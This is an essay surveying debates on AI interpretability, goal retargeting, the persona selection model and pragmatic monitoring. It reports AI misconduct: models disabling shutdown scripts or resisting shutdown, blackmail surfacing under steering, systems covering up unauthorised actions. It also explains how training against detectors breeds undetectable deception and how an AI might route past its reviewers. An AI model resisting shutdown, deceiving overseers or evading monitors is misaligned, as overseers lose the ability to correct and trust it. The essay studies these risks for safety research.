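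A plan can also be readable and still impossible to judge. Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on physics they didn't know. He thinks any plan powerful enough to protect the world from other AI systems would be like this. This argument is a good reason not to rely on checking plans one by one. It is a weaker objection to reading an AI's goals, since knowing that the AI meant no harm would be useful even if nobody could follow its plan.

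### Training against a detector

If researchers can detect bad thoughts, they might train the AI not to have them. Yudkowsky objects that this training selects partly for better-aligned thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

For example, suppose that training could produce 1,000 versions of a system. Of these, 900 are harmless, 90 have harmful plans that the detector catches, and 10 have harmful plans that it misses. If developers check one version at random and it passes, the chance that it is harmful falls from 10% to 10 in 910, or about 1%. Training against the detector until only versions that pass remain also lowers the risk to about 1%, but the detector is then useless as a check because every remaining version passes.

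The problem gets worse if the hidden plans help the system score well, for example by cheating on its tasks. If each further round of training doubled the number of versions with such plans relative to the harmless ones, the 10 would grow to 1,280 after seven rounds, compared with 900 harmless versions. The argument therefore depends on the bad thoughts being useful in training, and on the system being able to keep their benefits while avoiding the detector.

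Both conditions seem realistic for today's models. Alexander gives the example of a detector for thoughts about cats. If the concept of cats helps a model predict text, and developers penalise the direction that represents it, training can move the concept to another direction. Penalties applied after the main training are harder to escape this way, but the model may still reach the same result through related concepts, and attempts to block all of these damage other abilities. These problems do not apply to a detector that developers use only for monitoring, though developers could recreate them by discarding one system after another until the detector finds nothing.

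### Harm without a harmful thought

Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) argues that a better detector wouldn't be enough either. It describes a fictional AI that training has left with mechanisms that shut down the beginnings of any deceptive thought, including thoughts about people reviewing its work. The AI sends experiments to a biology lab run by people. While it prepares an unusually long list of instructions, a routine check finds that long lists have led to disproportionately long delays. These delays happen because people read long lists carefully and often reject them, but the AI has no memory of the rejections. It estimates a more than 1% chance that the lab will lock up for 200 years. It has learned to avoid accidents on that scale, so it looks for a way around the delay.

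The AI works out that delays also depend on how unfamiliar the instructions are and on the style of the operators' questions that day. Then it gets stuck, because its next thoughts would be about the operators, and the mechanisms block such thoughts. A monitoring process detects this and applies a method that has worked on other problems, translating the situation into an abstract graph in which the operators are nodes and numbers represent how carefully they check. An ordinary search of the graph finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so small requests before sending the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way past its reviewers without having a thought that its mechanisms detect as deceptive.

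Every step the AI takes in the story is also useful for other tasks. It uses the same kind of graph for strategy games and for routing traffic through networks, and it would be severely limited if it couldn't look at a problem in a new way. Soares concludes that there is no deceptive part to find and remove. It is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's aims, and a general problem-solver is good at discovering and using such facts.

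The story is deliberately fanciful, and Soares expects real AI thinking to be stranger. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would escape through a graph when something more mundane might do, which Soares accepted as a fair question. Xu added that researchers who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than just penalise deception. Soares replied that this training could fail in the same way, producing an AI that understands its own workings but doesn't care about reporting them.

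The same outcome has occurred in a real case without any reasoning. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, pause replication there, and resume normal replication once released. Nobody could have found a deceptive thought in them, because they had no thoughts. Ofria finally succeeded by watching for the specific unwanted result and stopping it when it began.

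Soares's argument assumes an AI that gains something by deceiving people and can combine general methods in new ways. Today's capable models meet the second condition, and in some situations the first. But the argument is stronger against a detector for one kind of thought than against legibility in general. In the story, the graph contains the operators and how carefully each one checks, so someone who could read it would have a good chance of noticing what the search was for. Soares allows for this, suggesting that developers might restrict the domains an AI can think in and have people review every new combination of methods that sharply raises the AI's expected success, though they would need to understand its mind very well. He also mentions building an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, which is the aim of retargeting.

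### Predicting an AI's thoughts

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, as their standard for how well people would need to understand an AI. Deep Blue's builders knew what each number in it meant and could predict with some confidence what changing one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that all interpretability work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure.

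The question came up again in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons. Yudkowsky responded that useful interpretability should let researchers predict an AI's thoughts, even where those thoughts differ from human ones. Prediction is a demanding test, since it's easy to fit an explanation to something a model has already done. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) had made a similar complaint. Researchers discovered grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, and only then used interpretability to explain it.

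Others also doubted that the neuron findings changed much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported that neurons have concise descriptions and that researchers can predict how they fire. This is a small step towards Yudkowsky's standard, but it is still far from predicting what a new, more capable system will think about a problem it has never been given.

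Critics also want better evidence from the pessimists. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and analogies. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth does have a testable implication. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers who look inside advanced models should find concepts like "electron" much more easily than concepts like "easy to understand".

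## The view that there is no single goal inside to redirect

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people could find the right concept inside a powerful AI, but both expect it to contain a planner working towards a goal. Rohin Shah expects something messier, where people might be able to read parts of it and still find no goal they could swap for another. He argued this in a long exchange with Wentworth under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

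Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline, but he preferred the elaborate schemes that Wentworth wanted to replace. They don't require a planner with a replaceable goal, and he thought the systems that matter would probably lack one. They can also use weak interpretability tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a tool that shows only whether particular neurons are active might let one debater point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such a tool. Wentworth agreed that the choice depended on these points.

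### Where the plans come from

Shah gave two reasons for doubting that there would be a goal to replace. First, saying that there would be one is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, which people know little about, and the arguments for it seemed weak to him. Second, a system that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best. But then most of the work of planning is coming up with those candidates, and a new goal may not change how the system does that.

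Suppose one possible plan in 10^12 serves the new goal well. A planner that looks at a million plans, generated without regard to that goal, has about a one in a million chance of seeing a good one. If the system's habits happen to raise the share of good plans to one in a thousand, the planner will see about a thousand of them. Replacing the goal changes how the planner ranks the plans it is given, so a redirected system might only pick the least bad of a million bad plans.

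Wentworth replied that a planner can generate good candidates for a new goal by relaxation, as in the maze. Shah knew the method but expected the rules of thumb in powerful systems to be far more specialised than today's. He then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind.

In one design, the whole AI is a planner with a single built-in goal. Shah saw no reason for training to keep such a planner general, since shortcuts specific to its one goal would make it faster. In the other design, the planner is a tool for the rest of the system, which works out a useful subgoal, gives it to the planner and acts on the result. If the planner on the five-by-five grid were such a tool, someone could change its goal from (1, 1) to (5, 5), and the agent would walk to the new corner, but the rest of the system would then send it somewhere else. The part that chooses the subgoals is the one that needs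 aligning, and it isn't clear how retargeting would help with that.

Wentworth said he meant roughly the design that uses the planner as a tool, except that much of the choosing happens inside the planner as it breaks a problem into pieces. This surprised Shah, who had thought a mesa-optimizer was the other design. Shah argued that something in the system must be deciding from moment to moment what to plan for, and asked whether Wentworth wanted to replace that part with a fixed goal. If an AI could work well that way, Shah asked, why wouldn't training have already done the same, with reward as the fixed goal?

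Wentworth answered that only the outermost call to the planner needs a new goal. If someone changes the route finder's goal from Seattle to Denver, they don't need to edit the inner calls, because the planner will make new ones that suit Denver.

Shah said that a trained program could plausibly have this design and that he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He had mainly been missing that the planner calls itself. He still expected more problems once someone filled in details such as where the system's concepts are. He also still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the kinds of task they had trained on, with search playing a minor role. The two ended up mostly agreeing about what would follow from Wentworth's design but disagreeing about whether training would produce it.

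Shah's question about reward never got a full answer. If training puts one fixed goal in overall control, an editor has something to replace. But if something less fixed is in control, Wentworth's reply doesn't show how to edit it.

Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training doesn't select for inner search, moved towards Wentworth's view after reading Wentworth's follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). But Vendrov noted that a planner that calls itself needs a loop, and a transformer runs through its layers only once for each token. He also rejected the argument that training favours compact programs. He reasoned that if it did, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but they could only roughly halve it before its performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution that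 leaves half the possible directions of change free is already a very broad target for training, and that those directions needn't line up with individual weights that someone could delete.

Reasoning models do have a loop, because they write out their thoughts and read them back. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, one critic found Shah's point about how much computation search takes ironic, since the industry was now investing in search that takes a great deal of it. The critic added that people could easily redirect such a search by changing the prompt or whatever judges the results. Shah agreed, but pointed out that a new prompt could already redirect any chatbot. If that keeps working all the way to superintelligence, alignment will not have been a problem. Retargeting is meant for a system with aims that its instructions don't control, and Shah still seriously doubted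 that the first AI systems to transform the world would represent such an aim explicitly enough for anyone to replace it.

### A chess engine that wants pawns

The Stockfish example from the same thread shows what a specialised system loses when its goal changes. The commenter's new goal was to maximise the largest number of pawns the engine ever has. Taken literally, this goal is met before the first move, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain any. A harder goal would be to keep as many pawns as possible until move 60.

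The engine would keep the rules of chess and its ability to look ahead, but its evaluation function, the formula that scores the positions where it stops looking ahead, would lose most of its usefulness. A University of Vermont guide to chess engines explains that much of such a formula consists of the weights on its terms, which include pawn configuration, mobility and threats. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so giving up a pawn to win a rook gains 4 points, and promoting a pawn to a queen gains 8. Both moves are mistakes under the new goal because each costs the engine a pawn. The endgame tables, which store the result of best play when few pieces remain, would also have to be recomputed because they are based on the old goal.

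The old knowledge also makes the search fast. If there are 35 legal moves in every position, looking eight moves ahead means examining 35^8 lines of play, or about 2.3 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method, skips lines that can't affect the choice. It saves nothing if the engine always tries the worst move first, but if the engine always tries the best move first, it has to examine only about 2 × 35^4 lines, or 3 million. Good guesses about which move to try first can make the search up to 750,000 times faster, and in an engine built to win, those guesses favor the moves that seem most likely to win.

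This is why the commenter expected that heuristics would multiply a system's speed and that general algorithms couldn't compete without them. An AI might have a concept of human values and still be poor at estimating how its actions would affect them in the long run. Learning to do this well could take as much training as the original task did. If people did that training after editing the AI's goal, they would also have to check that it hadn't changed the goal again.

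Another participant objected that a retargeted AI doesn't have to be equally good at everything. People can set out to build large cubes of iron, though most are much better at seeking status. The objector thought the worry mattered only if retargeted systems had to compete with unmodified ones, and didn't expect much competition, because people who could retarget one AI could probably retarget all the relevant ones. These would then pursue human values inefficiently, but well enough. The commenter replied that even moderate competition would matter, because the gap between retargeted and unmodified systems might be as large as the one between modern deep learning and earlier methods.

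The objector's answer is reasonable if every developer of powerful AI uses the tools, but it is not very reassuring if some refuse, since they would have the faster systems. The commenter also pointed out that a capable AI will build specialised tools of its own, as people do. An AI that had human values as its goal would then face the same problem as its developers, because it's much easier to train a tool on something measurable than on what people care about.

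### Whether an adult could be retargeted

Shah expected that nobody could retarget an adult human, even with full ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth disagreed, citing a man who had built an office prototype, dealt with neighbours' complaints at a party, set a website's moderation policies and organised April Fools' jokes. He took this as evidence that the planning part of the man's mind switched to new goals all the time.

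But he took on these tasks because they were his job, which he presumably had reasons for doing. He could have refused any of them. His example is good evidence that a person's planner takes goals from the rest of the person, but much weaker evidence that there is an outermost place where an editor could write a goal that the rest of the person would serve. Shah's own doubt was that someone with a new goal wired in might pursue it badly, because he thinks people, too, are mostly tuned to what they have practised and search relatively little.

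### Values as many separate influences

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which describes minds that need not have an outermost goal. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards built up and certain situations activate. A baby who has enjoyed the sugar in juice acquires a shard that makes it reach for a juice pouch when it sees one. The baby has other shards for playing with toys and getting adults' attention, and it may switch between these pursuits as its surroundings change.

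Most shards concern things in the world model, such as juice, and not just sensations. They influence a planner by making bids. For example, the juice shard might bring juice to mind in situations where doing so has led to plans that involve drinking it. This would be one answer to Shah's question about what sets the planner's subgoals. Many shards would set them, so replacing one would leave the others in place.

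Turner also argues that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, without necessarily making reward the system's goal. Critics reply that as training tasks become more varied, fewer things other than reward will accompany it in all of them, so training should increasingly favour systems that pursue reward directly.

If shard theory is right, developers should work on the system's history of rewards, choosing which situations it meets, in what order, and what to reward in each, so that good influences form and come to dominate. Turner thinks that dividing alignment into outer and inner parts turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. On this view, the training signal needn't express human values perfectly as long as it produces good values. However, nobody has a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. Small networks trained on identical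 data can also learn different internal solutions because they started from different random weights, which suggests that shaping values this precisely will be difficult.

A mind made of shards might not stay divided. A shard for staying healthy can steer someone away from a sweet shop, and then the shard for eating sweets never gets another reward. Suppose each shard has a strength z, and its chance of controlling behavior is proportional to e^z. Two shards with a strength of 1 have equal chances. If further rewards raise the health shard to 4 while the other stays at 1, the health shard controls behavior e^4/(e^4 + e^1), or about 95%, of the time. Turner expects a wide range of such minds to end up pursuing something close to a single objective. Retargeting might then become possible, but only after the system had developed its own goal.

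### A character that training selects

Developers first train a language model to predict text of all kinds (pre-training), then train it further to be a useful assistant (post-training). *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches the model to portray a huge range of characters, because predicting what people write requires a grasp of what they believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, the goals that matter are mainly the Assistant's, in roughly the way that Hamlet's goals belong to Hamlet. The three researchers work at Anthropic and credit the general idea to earlier writers.

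The proposal explains some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the idea, gives the example of Claude promising Anthropic's staff that it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The proposal also explains emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code leads it to express a desire to harm people, because the model learns what sort of character would write such code.

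Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer slips a security flaw into half of their programs, and a conscientious one into 0.1%. A single flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 500, from 1:99 to 500:99, which is a probability of about 83%. But if the user asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would write it and the probability would stay at 1%. Researchers have found that adding such requests to the training examples, a method called inoculation prompting, prevents the broader misalignment.

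Work on models' internals also supports the proposal. Researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. If models generally reuse concepts like this, an assistant's motives should be fairly easy to read, and should resemble ambition or resentment more than something alien. Marks and colleagues warn, though, that reused concepts may just be the easiest ones for current methods to find.

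The character would then be the right target for intervention. Developers could add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, use inoculation prompts, and monitor or steer the directions that represent traits such as sycophancy. They would also have to consider what each training example implies about the Assistant. For example, training it to deny knowing its confidential instructions, rather than to decline to reveal them, may teach it to lie. A goal might be hard to replace by itself because the model could infer a whole personality from it.

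This approach is enough only if the character accounts for all of the system's goal-directed behaviour, and Marks and colleagues are unsure that it does. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether to ask about a dice problem or ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to predict the user's next word, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. It gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Before post-training, the model typically gave each side about 50% across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. This could mean that the underlying model has preferences, or that it adds some of the Assistant's traits to everything it portrays.

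They also describe how a system could deceive people without containing a deceptive character. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth. In that second case, someone who examined both characters would find no intention to deceive, because the deception comes from switching between them.

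More post-training could make characters a poorer guide to an AI's behaviour. Networks that start from random weights and learn only by playing themselves have become superhuman at chess and Go, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their character-based account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could. A language model trained hard enough on long tasks might then develop the kind of planner Wentworth expects, alongside the character it portrays.

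## The view that partial reading is the achievable aim

The fourth view is mostly about what researchers can achieve, whereas the first three are about how a powerful AI will be organised. Its holders doubt that anyone will fully understand such a system in time, but think tools that show part of its thinking can still make it safer. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved in this direction after years of aiming for complete understanding.

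### One safeguard among several

Complete understanding would be very useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers who could look inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers now have to find each jailbreak by trial and error. People should also look at an AI's thoughts to find out whether it is honest, because a clever AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its thoughts seems much harder.

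Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to accept this argument. He rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He agreed that an AI can fool tests of its behaviour, but thought people were holding those tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Tools for reading activations make errors too, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against.

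Proving that a model contains no deception is especially hard. Suppose researchers understand 99.9% of the weights in a trillion-weight model and find nothing wrong. The remaining billion weights are enough for a small language model. A reader of Nanda's essay suggested running only the part that people understand. Another replied that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

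Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He didn't expect current lines of research on either behaviour or internals to achieve this against a superintelligence. He was less sure what would happen once AI systems did the research, since they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of work by brilliant people.

Nanda therefore recommended combining many imperfect safeguards. Suppose one monitor reads an AI's chain of thought, another reads its activations, and each catches 90% of attempts at sabotage. Only 1% of attempts get past both if the monitors fail independently, but 10% do if they fail on the same attempts, which is no better than using one monitor. Nanda values interpretability largely because its errors should differ from those of behavioural tests.

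Partial reading also makes a long deception risky. If an AI needs 20 deceptive steps and each carries an independent 30% chance of detection, it will get through all of them about 0.08% of the time. But the steps may not be independent, because an AI that has found one way of thinking that the detector misses can use it at every step. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, introduced the episode with the hope of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Whether that would be enough depends on which concepts are missed.

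### The case against starting from the smallest parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who doubted in their AI Frontiers article that anyone could explain a huge model briefly, are more critical. They think mechanistic interpretability has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They attribute this to the mistaken assumption that people can explain a complex network from the bottom up, by finding the mechanisms its small parts form. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns spread across many neurons.

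Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, without tracking individual molecules. Steering along a mean difference also works without anyone knowing what the individual neurons do. However, pressure is an average over a vast number of molecules that behave similarly. If a few unusual components produced an AI's deception, a method that measured only broad patterns could miss them.

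Chris Potts was sceptical of Cammarata's essay on neurons, but he considers it unfair to say that interpretability has achieved little. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he points out that in 2013 two researchers used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that beat the best existing ones. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. These examples show that studying a network's workings can help improve what AI can do, but finding a hidden motive may be much harder.

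### What DeepMind's team gave up

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, their own and others'. They couldn't rule out that it would succeed with more time, and they didn't want everyone to stop. But they thought most researchers joining the field would do more good by working directly on safety problems.

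Several obstacles had persisted, including superposition, which Cammarata now disputes. Another was that ablation can mislead, because other parts of the network often compensate for the part removed. Models had also come to rely more on long chains of thought, conversations and outside tools, so explaining a decision may require following thousands of passes through the network, with some randomness in the choice of each word. This last obstacle remains even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

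Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics that also help them perform well. They think interpretability has succeeded by studying the legible structure and has made little progress on the heuristics. They are willing to ignore the heuristics or try to limit their effects. This would be a poor strategy if the heuristics could produce dangerous behaviour by themselves.

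### Measuring progress by results

The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would clearly help to make advanced AI safe. It then looks for a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that gives them objective feedback. For example, developers will want to know how future models behave when they don't think they are being tested. One proxy task is to try to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a steering vector they made from a single pair of prompts.

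Another project addressed misleading cues in training data that nobody can realistically remove. As a proxy task, the researchers trained a model on data in which every example had such a cue and tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning it. After several failures, they succeeded by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training. The same method can prevent emergent misalignment.

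The team emphasized tasks partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into possible concepts. In early 2024 the researchers worked on making these tools reconstruct activations more accurately, but they couldn't tell what the added accuracy would allow anyone to do. They learned more by testing the tools on practical tasks, where simpler methods often worked better if the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

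A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers might claim to know why a model deceives people, predict that a small change to its prompt will stop the deception, and then try the change. Nanda and colleagues consider this kind of test better evidence than a feature that merely looks meaningful.

They recommend trying the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. The team read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they told it to put the shutdown first, it always complied. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally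 resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described a more serious case that he thought might arise, in which a model puts a major security flaw into important monitoring code. People would need a rigorous account of whether the model had meant to do this or was confused before they could respond properly. Interpretability researchers could help provide that account without understanding the whole model.

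### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these work together. Lindsey's (2026) *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned thoughts that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models think and how their training generalises.

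One reason is that reading what models write may soon catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another reason is that there are now incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what a model was thinking when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision.

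The tools can be useful even when they are far from perfect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an interpreter that helped Anthropic diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, even though the interpreter's training didn't directly reward truthful explanations.

### Tools that could fail when people need them most

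A method can do well on a proxy task but fail on the systems it was meant for. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Suppose it catches 99% of lies that involve such a thought and 5% of the others. If 95% of the lies in a test are explicit, it catches about 94% of all the lies in that test. If only 10% of a later model's lies are explicit, it catches about 14% of that model's lies, and the test results would not have revealed this weakness.

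The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how easily researchers could stop too soon. Several steering vectors kept the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't bring out the blackmail that appeared with a better vector. Anyone who had only counted mentions of testing would have thought all these vectors worked. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake, because a vector that makes a model behave worse may have introduced the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened with Sonnet, but think it is important to check.

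They recommend that researchers regularly try to break their own methods, test them on different data, and replace a proxy task that no longer tracks the real goal. Researchers can also make a task more realistic by handicapping themselves. For example, people may be unable to judge a superhuman AI's outputs, so researchers could practise by showing a current model's outputs only to a weaker model and not looking at them themselves.

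When no good proxy exists yet, the team usually prefers to wait until models are more capable. It is doing this for models that might reason in vectors instead of words. Detecting deception in them would be extremely important, but the researchers know too little about what these models will be like. Waiting is reasonable if the problem appears in a mild form first. But if it appears only in systems that are already dangerous, as Yudkowsky expects of some of the worst problems, a good proxy task may come too late to be useful.

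Judging research by such tasks could also discourage work that leads to deeper understanding. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in a comment on DeepMind's post. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thought that people who consider only plans that will produce benefits within ten years are less likely to make such discoveries. He said much of the AI safety field seemed to have given up on solving alignment, although he thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than some other work. Shah replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that many people sincerely expect these to reduce the risk from AI substantially.

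Leo Gao defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really happening inside a model. He also sees progress towards simpler and more accurate accounts of how networks perform particular tasks. Someone who understood why the lie detector worked might be able to say which lies it would miss.

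Members of DeepMind's team disagree about how much research of this kind there should be. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should pursue it, but think too many already do because they enjoy it. They would also welcome a complicated new method if it outperformed simple ones on an important task.

### What the view assumes about future AI

Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous AI systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. If those systems are very different, today's experiments will be less useful, though the same is true of nearly all experimental safety research. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives within two to five years, because the dangerous models would then be likely to resemble current ones most closely.

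Partial reading is most valuable if there is a period when AI is dangerous but can't yet defeat every safeguard. In his essay on deceptive AI, Nanda argued that systems at this stage would be much easier to evaluate and control than a superintelligence, and could still do extremely useful work. He saw three options for superintelligence itself: not building it, relying on weaker AI systems to find better safeguards, or deploying it without reliable safeguards and hoping for the best. If AI passed through the intermediate stage in a few months, weaker systems might have little time to find those better safeguards.

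The view also requires that the safeguards don't all weaken together. In 2025 Nanda thought monitoring the chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early transformative systems, because a model working at the limit of its abilities would need to write down its intermediate steps. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI replied that the systems people most wanted to control might reason in ways nobody could observe. The decline in monitorability that Lindsey reports supports this concern, so people may have to rely more on tools for reading activations than Nanda recommended.

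## Whether AI systems form the concepts people use

To point an AI's planner at a new goal, people have to find a concept inside the system to use as that goal. Reading even part of its thinking is possible only if that part can be translated into terms people understand. Both tasks are much easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, which is that many different minds facing the same world will form roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth traces most of his dispute with Yudkowsky to this premise.

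An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work by three other researchers, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because the hairs' movements never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. An animal with quite different aims would have the same reason to ignore the hairs.

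### Several claims in one

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that many kinds of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Any of these claims could fail without the others. For instance, the world might have compact summaries that people have never noticed.

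*Natural Abstractions* breaks convergence down into more specific conditions. Most minds would have to draw their concepts from the same limited stock, and this stock would have to be roughly discrete. A mind could keep track of a gear's speed and its temperature, or only of some mixture, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. If minds used arbitrary mixtures, the possible concepts would form a continuous range, and nobody could be sure which one an AI had. A general intelligence would also need to be able to learn any concept in the stock when required. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can learn it from a few examples.

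In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth finds some evidence in how children learn words. He points out that babies learn "apple" from one or two examples. A learner with no expectations would need far more. If pictures were made of just nine squares, each black or white, there would be 2^9 = 512 possible pictures and 2^512 ways of sorting them into apples and everything else. Each labelled picture rules out at most half of the remaining ways, so the learner would need all 512 labels. For pictures of a million bits, it would need 2^1,000,000 labels. Babies must therefore already have a short list of things that a word might mean. This is good evidence that people share their concepts with each other, but people also have similar brains, so it is weak evidence about AI.

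### What chaos leaves behind

Wentworth's standard physical example is an ideal gas, a simplified gas whose molecules bounce around in a closed box. The motion is chaotic, so every collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of the molecules. If each collision multiplies the error by 10, an observer who starts with an error of one part in 10^20 knows nothing useful about a molecule's path after 20 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. A superintelligence could start with better measurements, but measurements ten times as precise would let it predict only one more collision.

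Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that these few quantities soon contain everything that any observer can use to predict the gas. For a gas of single atoms, for example, the pressure is

P = 2E / 3V

where E is the total energy and V is the volume. Two boxes with the same energy and volume have the same pressure, however differently their atoms are arranged. People, aliens and AI systems would all have to use these quantities, or others that contain the same information. The reason lies in the gas, so it doesn't depend on how their minds work.

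Wentworth's telephone theorem extends this idea to other systems. According to the theorem, information can stay relevant over a long distance only if each step conserves it almost perfectly. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each person reverses it 1% of the time. After n people, the probability that the message is right is (1 + 0.98^n)/2. This is about 57% after 100 people and 50.002% after 500, which is barely better than guessing.

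But the gas is a very favourable case. Someone who cared about a single molecule over the next billionth of a second would need other concepts. One reader of the 2025 update pointed out that methanol freezes at −98°C. Scientists can calculate this by simulating the molecules, but nobody has a simple explanation of why it isn't −96°C, and a diagram of the causes would have arrows going everywhere. The reader suspected that people prefer tidy diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. If so, some human concepts reflect the limits of human minds, and a larger mind might not need them.

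### A concept that other minds can reconstruct

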